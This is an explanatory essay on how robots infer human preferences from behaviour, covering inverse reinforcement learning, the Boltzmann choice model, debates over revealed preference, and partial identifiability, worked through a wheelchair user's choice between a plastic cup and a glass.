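# When robots infer what people want from how they behave: unforeseen actions and who answers for them

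## How a robot learns what a person wants by watching

A preference-learning robot infers what a person wants from what the person does, then acts on that inference. Its evidence can be a deliberate demonstration or an everyday choice of one cup over another. Engineers have applied the method to household robots and self-driving cars, though its largest published use is in route planning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how a team fitted a model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

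A robot that learns what a person wants by watching them can do something nobody planned. An action is *unforeseen* if neither the robot's designers nor its user expected it, even if every part of the machine worked. It is *unaccountable* if it does harm and no one has to explain it, take the blame for it or pay compensation.

### Why designers stopped writing the objective by hand

For most of the history of artificial intelligence, people wrote down an objective and the machine looked for the best way to reach it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this the "standard model" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. It works well for chess, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. But housework has no obvious scoring rule to give a robot. Rawat and Rust mention cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples.

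Driving shows how hard it is to write down everything people want. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that people who are asked what they want from an autonomous car answer "collision avoidance", but that this is only one of their many preferences. Very safe cars drive too slowly and brake so often that their passengers feel sick. Sadigh has often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had followed its programmers' rule and stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind. Adding rules helps only so much, because each rule also needs a weight. In The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), Jordan Alexander asks readers to imagine deciding exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

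Even a careful list covers only the situations its author thought of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe Alice, an engineer who expects her robot to cross grass and dirt and scores only those two surfaces. When the robot comes to lava, its terrain detector returns a meaningless classification, so the resulting score is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in. The example is deliberately dramatic, but Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, treat the underlying problem as normal for robots outside the factory, which meet combinations of tasks and constraints that no one can list in advance.

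Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating Alice's written objective as evidence, gathered on grass and dirt, about what she wanted, rather than as the definition of it. If a written objective is only evidence, it has no special standing over other evidence, such as people's behaviour, which is far more plentiful than written objectives.

Russell draws the general conclusion. People are entitled to pursue their own objectives, he argues, but machines have no such entitlement and should pursue the objectives of people. Since people can seldom state those completely, the machine has to start out unsure of them. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) puts this as three principles:

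1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." So the robot has no separate goal, such as a tidy kitchen, that could compete with what its user wants.
2. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." Nobody loads a finished objective into it, and Russell expects the resulting doubt to make it defer to people, an idea that he and his colleagues study in formal models called assistance games.
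3. "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." What people write down or say counts too, as one more thing that they do.

The technical work starts with the third principle. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour has to assume something about how the two are connected, because behaviour does not directly show the preference behind it.

### From behaviour to a reward function

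Researchers usually represent a person's preferences formally as a **reward function**, a rule that gives every situation or action a number for how good it is. It could include "minus 3 for stepping on the rug". A **policy** is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation, or the probability that it takes each action. It could include "walk round the rug".

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. **Inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL) instead takes observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Russell developed the idea in 1998, and in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) he and Andrew Ng set out three ways to compute such a function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel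 and Ng proposed using IRL for tasks such as driving, where an expert can show the right trade-offs more easily than write them down.

The assumption that makes this possible is the **behavioural model**: an account of how a person's preferences produce the person's behaviour. Ng and Russell used the simplest one, that the person always does what is best by their own reward function. But as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out, people make mistakes and have limited information and limited time to think. Many algorithms therefore assume that the person is **Boltzmann-rational**, which means that they choose better options more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general version.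 In its simplest form, the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c from a set of options C is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. In words: multiply the value of the option by β, raise the number e (about 2.72) to that power, and divide by the total of the same quantity for all the options. Where a choice has later consequences, the value that goes in is everything the person can expect to gain from that point on, and not just the immediate reward.

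The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose one of two options is better by one unit. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, so they pick the better one half the time. At β = 1 they pick it 73 percent of the time, and at β = 3 about 95 percent. As β grows without limit, that share approaches 100 percent.

Jeon and colleagues derive this formula for a person who settles for "good enough". If we know only how far the person falls short of the best option on average, the formula gives the distribution that assumes least about the rest. Economists use the same formula for a different reason. Rawat and Rust explain that in economists' models, the person may choose perfectly well every time, but the choices look random because the observer cannot see everything the person sees. The formula therefore covers both mistakes and choices made for good reasons that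 the robot missed, without distinguishing between them.

The assumption is also popular partly because it is convenient. Rawat and Rust call the economists' version restrictive, but note that it saves a great deal of computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) contains the blunter objection that random noise cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally.

### One inference, from watching to acting

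Jeon and colleagues illustrate their method with a person crossing a floor with a rug on it. The numbers below are invented, but the steps are from their method.

1. *Observe.* The person could walk straight across the rug and instead goes round it, which takes one extra step.
2. *Assume a behavioural model.* Here the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and had two options, across or round. The second half of that assumption matters as much as the first, because the formula compares the chosen option with those that the person turned down, and the robot usually has to guess what they were.
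3. *Score candidate reward functions.* Take two candidates. Under both, an extra step costs 1. Under the first the rug makes no difference, and a person with that reward function would go round only 27 percent of the time. Under the second, stepping on the rug costs 3, and the person would go round 88 percent of the time. If the robot's program gives the candidates equal odds to begin with, Bayes' rule moves the second one up to 77 percent after a single detour and to 91 percent after two.
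4. *Plan with the best one.* The robot now has to carry a basket across the same floor. It adds up the reward for each route under the second candidate, and goes round the rug.

The third step multiplies how probable a candidate was beforehand by how probable it makes the behaviour. In symbols, P(r | c) is proportional to P(c | r, C) · P(r). Real systems have far more than two candidates, often the continuous range of possible settings of a neural network, and Jeon and colleagues note that the full calculation is then often intractable. One common shortcut is to keep only the candidate that fits the data best. In the rug example, the robot would then discard the remaining 9 percent of doubt before moving.

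The same method works for behaviour that nobody meant as a lesson. A person who switches the robot off could have let it carry on, so switching it off is evidence that carrying on was worse. A push on the robot's arm counts as a choice among all the pushes the person could have given. Jeon and colleagues also include a row of shoes by the front door, since somebody must have lined them up and thought the result worth the effort.

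### Why not just copy the person?

Suppose someone moves the rug from the living room to the hall. A robot that had copied the person's path would still go around the spot in the living room where the rug used to be, then roll over the rug in the hall. A robot that had learned "minus 3 for stepping on the rug" would cross the living room directly and go around the rug in the hall.

Copying is still a serious method. Its standard form, behaviour cloning, fits a policy directly to recorded pairs of situation and action, without a reward function. It can teach a robot things that a person can easily show but would struggle to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field. Its weakness, according to the same survey, is that a small error, such as a misaligned grasp, can carry the robot into situations that the recordings do not contain.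 A change in the surroundings can do the same. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even a slight change in how actions turn out is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function remains usable and at most needs extending to the new situations. Ng and Russell made the same case in 2000, calling the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

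Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk and then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by an advanced form of imitation failed completely. A method designed to separate the reward from the workings of the ant's body produced a reward function that still applied, and the ant developed a new, crawling gait when it was trained on that function again. Economists likewise rely on preferences that still apply when conditions change to study policies that no government has tried. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data held almost no examples of a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences and used them to predict what buyers would do at other tax rates.

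Still, a learned reward function may not carry over to new conditions. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it can do so "in principle", but their method depends on watching the expert under several different conditions, which a robot in somebody's kitchen may never get to do. New objects are also a problem. *GIFT* (2026) gives the example of a reward function learned from demonstrations with a paintbrush, which may assign arbitrary values to modelling clay. This is the same problem as Alice's lava, except that here the objective was learned from demonstrations instead of written by a person.

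Skalse and Abate observe that if inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is used only for imitation, the inferred preferences need not be the person's real ones, as long as they improve the imitation. But a robot that is supposed to help a particular person needs to infer that person's real preferences.

### The cup and the glass

Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, have built a system of that helping kind. It watches a user at home through a camera and compares the tasks that the user does alone with those that the user hands to the robot. A vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text together, rates each task on 15 demands, such as grip strength and reaching overhead, and a simple statistical model learns which demands go with a request for help. (The statistical model is a logistic regression, which has the same mathematical form as the Boltzmann formula with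 two options.)

In one test, the user did jobs that didn't involve reaching high, asked for help with jobs that did, and then said "help me with the laundry". In 9 of 10 trials, at least one of the system's top two suggestions involved reaching high and helped get the washer started. The most common such suggestion was to move a piece of clothing off the top of the dryer. When Aliasghari and Nejat removed the preference model, neither of the top two suggestions involved reaching high in 7 of the 10 trials. The trials used recorded videos and the researchers scored the results themselves, so the test shows that the system picks up a pattern, but not whether a real user would have wanted that help. A wrong guess also does little harm here, because the user chooses from the suggestions before the robot does anything.

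A simpler case has no list of suggestions and only one choice. A woman who uses a wheelchair has a plastic cup on a low shelf and a glass on a high one. Over ten mornings, a robot watches her take the plastic cup nine times and the glass once. The robot's arm can reach both shelves. This morning the robot must fetch her a drink, so it has to choose between the cup and the glass.

Nine mornings in ten is a probability of 0.9 for the plastic cup against 0.1 for the glass, or odds of 9 to 1. The Boltzmann formula turns those odds into a difference in value. Divide the probability of one option by the probability of the other, and the sum at the bottom of the formula cancels. Then take the natural logarithm, which gives the log-odds:

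ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 = β · [r(plastic cup) − r(glass)]

With β set to 1, taking the plastic cup was worth about 2.2 units more to her than taking the glass. More than one set of preferences would produce that gap.

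## What choices reveal about preferences, and what economists and philosophers dispute

From the ten mornings, the robot calculated a number, 2.2, for how much more the woman valued the plastic cup than the glass. Economists have made this kind of inference since 1938 and call it **revealed preference**. For much of that time, they and the philosophers who study their work have argued about what such a number measures.

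### The weak axiom

Economists in the 1930s explained what people bought by the utility they got from it, but most thought nobody could measure utility. The explanation tended to be circular: a shopper bought tea because it gave her more utility, and the evidence for the utility was that she bought the tea. Paul Samuelson wanted to remove "the last vestiges of utility analysis" and start from the purchases, so he needed a condition that an observer could check. His condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if a person chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y when x is available. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, call it the simplest test of whether a person is maximising anything at all.

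In a shop, "available" means affordable. Suppose apples cost 1 euro and loaves 2 euros, and a shopper spends 6 euros on four apples and one loaf. She could have bought two apples and two loaves for the same money, so her choice reveals a preference for the first basket. The next week apples cost 2 euros and loaves 1 euro, and she again spends 6 euros, this time on two apples and two loaves. She has still obeyed the axiom, because the first basket now costs 9 euros, more than she spent. If apples had cost 1 euro and loaves 3 euros, the second basket would have cost 8 euros and the first 7. Buying the second would then have broken the axiom, because she could have afforded the basket she had earlier preferred.

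The weak axiom only catches direct reversals. Someone who takes a cup over a glass, a glass over a mug and a mug over a cup, with each pair on offer once, has reversed nothing, but no ranking fits all three choices. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a strong axiom that rules out such circles. Then in 1967 Sydney Afriat dealt with the situation that researchers are actually in, where they have a finite list of purchases. He proved that a slightly looser version of Houthakker's condition holds exactly when some utility function would explain every purchase on the list. One way to check is to look for a utility number U and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

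U_s − U_t ≤ λ_t · p_t · (x_s − x_t)

Here x_t is the basket bought in week t and p_t the prices that week, so p_t · (x_s − x_t) is how much more basket s would have cost in week t than the shopper spent. λ_t is roughly the utility of one more euro. In the first week the other basket would have cost the same, so U₂ − U₁ is at most 0. In the second week it would have cost 3 euros more, so U₁ − U₂ is at most 3λ₂. Setting U₁ to 1, U₂ to 0 and both λs to 1 meets both conditions, as do many other values.

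If both the cup and the glass were available every morning, the woman fails the test, because she chose the cup nine times and the glass once. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants also chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow. The Boltzmann formula allows for such choices by giving them a probability instead of ruling them out.

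Some choices fail consistency tests because two people's choices are treated as one person's. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that household spending often fails these tests, which is why economists turned to models in which household members have their own preferences and bargain with each other. A robot that pools everyone's choices in a shared kitchen could mistake two people with consistent preferences for one person with inconsistent preferences.

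### A pattern of choice, or evidence of something else

People who talk about revealed preference can mean either of two claims. The first is that preferences *are* patterns of choice, so "she prefers the cup" just means that she takes the cup, or would take it, when she could have the glass. The second is that choices are *evidence* of preferences, which are something else, presumably states of mind. Demuynck and Hjertstrand write in this second way when they describe choices as giving information about a consumer's "underlying preferences".

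A robot that infers preferences needs only the claim that choices are evidence of them. To apply Bayes' rule to the detour round the rug, it needed hypotheses that made the detour more or less likely, but it didn't have to settle what a preference ultimately is. It also doesn't need the stricter doctrine, held by some economists, that choices are the *only* admissible evidence. If the woman says "the glass, please", the robot can use that too.

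So an objection to revealed preference may refute the claim about patterns without affecting the robot's inferences. Two objections do affect them, though, because they concern how much the robot can learn from a choice.

### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, challenged the axioms themselves. Suppose a dinner guest declines the last apple in a bowl, but when the bowl holds a second apple, she takes the first one. Her choices violate the weak axiom and most other standard consistency conditions, because she took an apple she had earlier declined even though she could still have gone without. Yet her choices make sense, since she wants an apple but thinks it rude to take the last one.

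Sen calls the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". He argues that the axioms compare choices from different menus without considering the chooser's reasons. Yet the same pair of choices can be muddled in one person and sensible in another, depending on what each is trying to do. He concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

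People can also learn something from the options they are offered. Luce and Raiffa described a diner who orders chicken when a restaurant offers chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frogs' legs. Presumably he takes the frogs' legs as a sign that the kitchen can cook a steak well.

This is a practical problem for a robot because the Boltzmann formula assumes menu independence, meaning that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* traces this property to the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom. Suppose the guest leaves the last apple nine times out of ten. The formula gives going without a weight of 9 and the apple a weight of 1. With a second, identical apple on offer, the formula predicts that she will go without 9 times in 11, or 82 percent of the time. In fact, she now nearly always takes one. Similarly,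 if the woman has been leaving the only clean glass for her daughter, a robot that watched her on those mornings will conclude that she dislikes glass, and will keep bringing the plastic cup even when there are six clean glasses on the shelf.

The usual reply is to describe the options better. "The last apple" and "an apple with another left over" are different options, and the inconsistency disappears once the observer lists them separately. This is a good reply, and engineers can apply it by giving the robot a feature for the number of glasses left. But they first have to know that the number of glasses matters and the colour of the shelf doesn't. They would learn that from knowing about the daughter or about manners, which is more or less what Sen said. The apple example doesn't stop choices from being evidence of preferences, but the evidence is only as good as the description of the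 options, which somebody other than the chooser usually writes.

### Acting on a mistaken belief

The other objection that matters for the robot is about belief, and its best-known advocate is the philosopher Daniel Hausman. What a person chooses depends on both what she wants and what she believes about the options. Her choice can change when only her beliefs do, so her choice alone cannot settle what she wants. Johanna Thoma, who defends revealed preference, gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste thinking that it is avocado cream. Anyone who concluded from this that Sam likes wasabi would make bad predictions about Sam.

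Now suppose the woman thinks all her glasses are chipped, but her sister replaced them last week and forgot to tell her. She takes the plastic cup every morning, although she would much rather drink from an unchipped glass. A robot that assumes she knows what is in the cupboard will wrongly conclude that she prefers plastic. If it then brings her the plastic cup, she is less likely to discover the new glasses.

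According to Rawat and Rust, economists and engineers usually handle this by assuming that people have **rational expectations**, meaning that their beliefs about what will follow from an action match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this assumption strong and at times dubious. Newer "model-free" methods also rely on it, though they can seem to avoid the issue because they never estimate how the world responds to actions.

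Dropping the assumption is hard because an observer generally has to hold preferences fixed to learn beliefs, or the other way round. Tennis is a rare case where an observer can hold preferences fixed. In a study that Rawat and Rust report, Anderson and colleagues could safely assume that a professional server wants to win the game, so they set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. They then inferred from the serves what the players believed about their chances with each serve direction, and attributed the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. The robot in the woman's kitchen can't use this method because it doesn't know what she wants.

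Cognitive scientists have built models that infer a person's beliefs and preferences together. These models assume that people plan sensibly based on beliefs that may be false, so either "thinks the glasses are chipped" or "dislikes glass" could explain the same behavior. A robot using such a model would at least have the right explanation among its candidates. Watching her make ten trips to the cupboard probably won't settle which explanation is right, but showing her a glass might.

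### Is there anything behind the pattern?

Hausman's point about belief also counts against the claim that preferences are patterns of choice. If they were, we could learn people's preferences from their choices alone, without knowing their beliefs. Critics add that economists often cite a preference as the cause of a choice. If the preference is the choosing, that explanation becomes "she chose coffee because she chose coffee". Most philosophers of economics have found these two arguments sufficient to reject the pattern view, but several have defended it in the last few years.

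Thoma's main example is a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants steady nerves. To fit both days into one consistent ranking, an economist has to distinguish options such as coffee with no meeting ahead and tea with a meeting ahead. But on the day without a meeting, the woman just wants a coffee and forms no attitude to the whole list of options. So the economist's ranking is neither an ordinary desire nor, usually, something she worked out before choosing. Thoma concludes that it is simpler to treat the ranking as a summary of what she would choose. Economists can then use it without taking sides on how people make decisions, and can apply it to people who decide in quite different ways.

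Thoma answers the belief argument by allowing economists to use beliefs, but only to describe the options. The economist describes each option as the person believes it to be, and includes a feature whenever the person would choose differently if she thought it absent. On this account, Sam chose what she took to be avocado, which seems to solve the wasabi problem without referring to anyone's motives.

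Christopher Clarke adds that "preference" is a technical term in economics, so it need not match the everyday word, and that everyday talk of desires is often too vague to build a science on. Kate Vredenburgh responds to the critics' argument about causes. On a widely used account of causation, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. If having a preference means choosing x in circumstances K, then changing K changes the person's choice, and a defender can offer this as the causal explanation that the critics said was missing.

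The philosopher Lukas Beck replied to all three in 2024. Against the supposed practical advantages, he points to functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, whatever they are made of. A functionalist can stay just as neutral about how brains work. On this view, the coffee drinker's preference could be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, even if she is unaware of most of it. In response to Thoma's rule about features, Beck asks why a feature would change someone's choice. The obvious answer is that the person's preferences respond to it, but then the rule relies on the motives it was meant to do without.

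Beck's reply about causes is a thought experiment. Someone who prefers coffee to tea normally also prefers a coin-flip chance of coffee to the same chance of tea. Suppose something interferes with her hand and she picks up the tea by accident. She would still choose the coin flip for coffee. So the first choice did not cause the second, and something behind both seems to have done so. Vredenburgh's version avoids this objection by intervening on circumstances instead of on the choice. But the circumstances then have to include what the person expects, and expectations are part of the psychology that the pattern view was supposed to avoid.

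Beck also uses an example from Francesco Guala, in which Tony and Vince both refuse to give money for the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony refuses because he thinks nobody else will give, and he is sorry that there will be no fair. Vince refuses because he hates Christmas fairs.

Beck's case is strongest here because the example concerns prediction. If the neighbours start giving, Tony will join in and Vince will not. A defender of the pattern view can record that difference once it happens, but someone who has noticed Tony's regret can predict it. The pattern view does not readily explain why regret should help predict behaviour.

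Beck's point about the coffee drinker is less decisive. An observer who sees her only on days without meetings could fit a ranking that always puts coffee above tea. Beck is right that this ranking would misdescribe what drives her, even though it fits every choice observed, and that it will fail on the first day she has a meeting. But believing in mental states only gives the observer a reason to look for such a day, without showing what she chooses then.

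A robot can fetch a cup whichever side is right. Beck would keep the economists' tools for inferring preferences, as long as other evidence supplements them. A robot that uses what people say as well as what they do already works that way.

### From what she chooses to what is good for her

Many economists go further and measure welfare by satisfied preferences, so that a person is better off the more of her preferences she satisfies. Li describes this tradition and its critics, who point out that preferences can rest on misinformation. Two other objections apply mainly to this claim about welfare.

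The first is commitment, in which a person does something because she thinks she ought to, even though she expects an alternative would leave her better off. The woman might take the plastic cup because it is her husband's turn to have the good glass. If she gets no pleasure from his having it and simply thinks it fair, her choice is a poor guide to her own welfare. Sen (1977), in *Rational fools*, objected to defining a person's interests by whatever she chooses, since on that definition nobody can act against her own interests.

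Her choice is still a good guide to what the robot should bring. She has decided to have the plastic cup, and a robot that brought her the good glass for the sake of her welfare would be interfering. Hausman takes a preference to be a ranking that includes everything the person considers relevant, including fairness. On this account she prefers the cup, but because her ranking takes fairness into account, it does not measure how well off the cup makes her.

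The second objection is that people may adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances, a general point that Li credits to Sen. These are called **adaptive preferences**, and the usual illustration is the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want in work, care and obedience. If someone has learned to want little because little was available to her, giving her what she wants does not show that she is doing well.

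Kanwal and Tran review research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. After years of taking the plastic cup because the glasses are too high, the woman in the wheelchair might really come to prefer plastic.

But she might still want a glass and be unable to get one. Then her preference has not adapted, and the robot has misjudged which options she had. It can check by putting both on the low shelf for a couple of weeks. If she switches to the glass, the height of the shelf was the problem. If she stays with plastic, either she always liked it, perhaps because it is light and does not shatter when she drops it, or she has come to like it. Her future choices may look the same in both cases, and the robot could distinguish them only by learning her history or talking with her about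 it.

Whether her preference is adaptive makes no difference to this morning's drink, since she wants the plastic cup either way. A robot that brought the glass because it had classified her preference as adaptive would override what she wants with a guess about what she would have wanted if her life had been different. Outsiders easily make such guesses about disabled people, and can mistake a considered preference for resignation.

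The objection is strong if the robot's records go to someone else. A housing office might see that she used plastic cups on two hundred mornings, conclude that she is content, and refuse to pay for lower cupboards. The office would be wrong to treat her preference as proof that she lacks nothing, because she adapted that preference to her circumstances.

### How the dispute reached AI

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors bring many of these arguments to bear on AI. They identify four assumptions that they think the field makes too readily:

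- People's behaviour is roughly what would best satisfy their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build AI systems to that standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their preferences added together.

Their central objection is that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a reward function records the preferences without the reasons. Two people might both prefer the plastic cup by 2.2 units, one because it is safe and the other because it is cheap. If they are offered an expensive shatterproof glass, their choices will differ, but a robot that has only the number 2.2 would have no reason to expect this.

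A single number also requires comparisons that a person may not have made. The woman may never have decided how much independence is worth to her compared with safety, but a reward function will still contain an exchange rate between them. *Beyond Preferences* suggests representing values as ranges, or as rankings with gaps, where people have not settled such questions. It also notes that the usual kind of reward function, which scores only the current situation, cannot express preferences that extend over time. If the woman likes a glass after many mornings of plastic, a robot with no memory of those mornings will treat the one glass in ten as noise.

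The paper concludes that reward learning is unsuitable outside narrow tasks and contexts in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another, which is a narrower claim than its title suggests. Fetching a drink is usually such a task. For a general-purpose assistant, the paper proposes aiming at the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to agree on. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors describe their arguments as brief and not meant to be decisive, and much of what they propose is a research programme, not a working alternative.

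Kanwal and Tran question a different assumption, that preferences stay fixed while a machine learns them. If a robot brings the woman plastic every morning, she gets more used to it and the robot gets more evidence that she likes it. They propose judging AI systems partly by how those systems change what people want over time. Their framework draws its evidence from other researchers' studies of human choice, so it does not show how strong this effect would be with a household robot.

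Economists have begun to apply revealed preference to AI agents. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, considers a person who delegates choices to an AI agent and wants to know whose preferences it is following. The model treats the agent's choices as a mixture of two rules, one based on the person's preferences and the other on the agent's own. Both are Luce rules, in which the probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of all available options, as in the Boltzmann formula. Suleymanov proves that an observer can generally recover how similar the two sets of preferences are, even from the agent's choices alone. The proof assumes that choices follow this form, but the example of the last apple shows that people's choices may not.

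Rawat and Rust are the most useful guide to how well choices serve as evidence of preferences in practice, because they bring together economists' choice models and inverse reinforcement learning. Some successful predictions support treating choices as evidence. In one early application, a model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes in data that the researchers had held back. In field experiments, economists have estimated preferences from an untreated group and accurately predicted how a treated group would change its behaviour.

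But Rawat and Rust also stress that such predictions depend on assumptions that are hard to verify. They give an example of a reward function that fits the choices perfectly but does not explain them, in which the reward for each choice is the logarithm of its probability. For the woman, that gives ln 0.9 ≈ −0.1 for the cup and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3 for the glass, which differ by the familiar 2.2. This is close to the pattern view written as a formula, since the reward contains only her pattern of choice. It will predict what she takes from the same shelves tomorrow, but this morning the robot is doing the reaching, and the 2.2 does not separate how much she likes the cup from how hard it is for her to get the glass.

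## Why the same behaviour fits many different preferences

Let p be how much more the woman likes drinking from plastic than from glass, and k how much harder it is for her to reach the high shelf than the low one, in the same units. With β set to 1, the ten mornings give

p + k = 2.2

and nothing else about p or k. Perhaps she likes plastic 2.2 units more and finds both shelves equally easy, so that p = 2.2 and k = 0. Or perhaps she likes glass 1.0 unit more but finds the high shelf 3.2 units harder, so that p = −1.0 and k = 3.2. Both accounts predict nine plastic cups in ten.

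Reaching takes the robot no effort, so only p should matter this morning. It should fetch the plastic cup on the first account and the glass on the second. More generally, it should fetch the glass whenever k is greater than 2.2, but k is unknown.

Ten mornings is a small sample, so the 2.2 is a rough estimate. Someone who takes the plastic cup 75 percent of the time, or 97 percent, could easily produce the same tally. Ten thousand mornings would make the estimate precise but would not separate p from k. This problem is called **partial identifiability**, which means that even perfect data on behaviour leave several reward functions possible. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give a very simple example in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, where an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A.

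The problem is older than inverse reinforcement learning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer could infer a controller's objective from its actions. In 1998 Russell noted that the inference has no unique answer. A reward function that scores everything the same makes every action optimal, so it fits anything a perfectly rational person might do.

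Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose that ambiguity between several reward functions is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. The cups example fails this test. Whether other cases pass depends largely on the source of the ambiguity, which can be the units of reward, shifts of reward that leave a rational person's choices unchanged, or uncertainty about how rational the person is.

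### The units are arbitrary

Adding 5 to the value of both cups changes nothing. In the Boltzmann formula, the extra 5 multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor and cancels. (In a task that the person can end early, an extra 5 for every step would matter, because it would pay her to keep going.)

Doubling all the values doesn't change the choices of someone who always picks the best option. For a Boltzmann-rational person, doubling a gap from 2.2 to 4.4 raises the odds of picking the better option from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, but halving β brings them back to 9 to 1. A robot that doesn't know β therefore cannot tell whether a person has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully.

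This hardly matters for a robot that serves one person, because the order of the options stays the same. It would matter in a shared household if the robot added the members' rewards together, since doubling one person's rewards would double her influence on the total.

A person who sometimes picks the worse option can reveal more about her preferences than one who never does. If the woman took the plastic cup every morning and the robot assumed that she was perfectly rational, it would learn only that p + k is not negative. The robot can arrive at the figure 2.2 because she took the glass one morning. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for people who compare whole sequences of behaviour. Error-free comparisons reveal only which sequence is better, but comparisons with Boltzmann-style noise also reveal by how much. They warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of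 the noise and on unlimited data.

### Moving reward from one step to another

Even if the robot knows that the woman is Boltzmann-rational and that β is exactly 1, it still can't separate p from k. We can see why by dividing the morning into two steps, reaching and drinking, and scoring the glass relative to the plastic cup.

| Account | Reaching for the glass | Drinking from the glass | Total |
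|---|---|---|---|
| She likes plastic, and reaching is easy | 0 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| She likes glass, and reaching is hard | −3.2 | +1.0 | −2.2 |

The second row is the same as the first, except that she loses 3.2 when she reaches for the glass and gains 3.2 when she drinks from it, like the deposit on a returnable bottle. The total is the same, so she makes the same choice.

The general version of this is **potential shaping**. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ as follows:

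new reward = old reward + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A drink of water takes so little time that we can set γ to 1. Holding the glass has a potential of −3.2, and every other state has a potential of 0. The rule adds a state's potential when a route enters it and subtracts it when the route leaves, so the changes cancel everywhere except at the starting point. The total rewards of all routes from the same starting point therefore shift by the same amount, and the routes keep their ranking. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment.

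The two rows lead the robot to fetch different cups because the guarantee covers only routes that begin in the same state. When the woman reaches for a cup herself, she always begins in front of the cupboard with empty hands. When the robot reaches for her, it decides whether she begins with a glass or a plastic cup in her hand. These two starting states have different potentials, so the deposit that cancelled over her whole morning no longer cancels.

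### Moving reward between outcomes

Reward can also shift between the possible results of one action. Suppose that when the woman takes the glass, it slips and breaks one time in ten, and that taking it is worth −1 to her on average. Several reward functions give that average:

- A broken glass costs her 10, and an unbroken one costs nothing.
- The glass costs her 1 whether it breaks or not.
- An unbroken glass costs her 2, and a breakage is worth 8, because she enjoys the crash. (0.9 × −2 + 0.1 × 8 = −1.)

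She chooses by the average, so she behaves the same way in all three cases. Skalse and colleagues call any change of this kind S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. A robot with a perfect grip never breaks the glass, so the same three reward functions give it 0, −1 and −2 for taking the glass.

Redistribution also lets results that never happen have any value, because they contribute nothing to the average. If no glass has ever fallen into the woman's lap from above, her choices put no limit on how bad that would be.

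Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β, all the remaining ambiguity comes from potential shaping, redistribution, or both. The ambiguity is greater for a perfectly rational person, because the reward can change in any way that keeps the same actions best in every state, so the glass could be worse by 2.2 or by 200.

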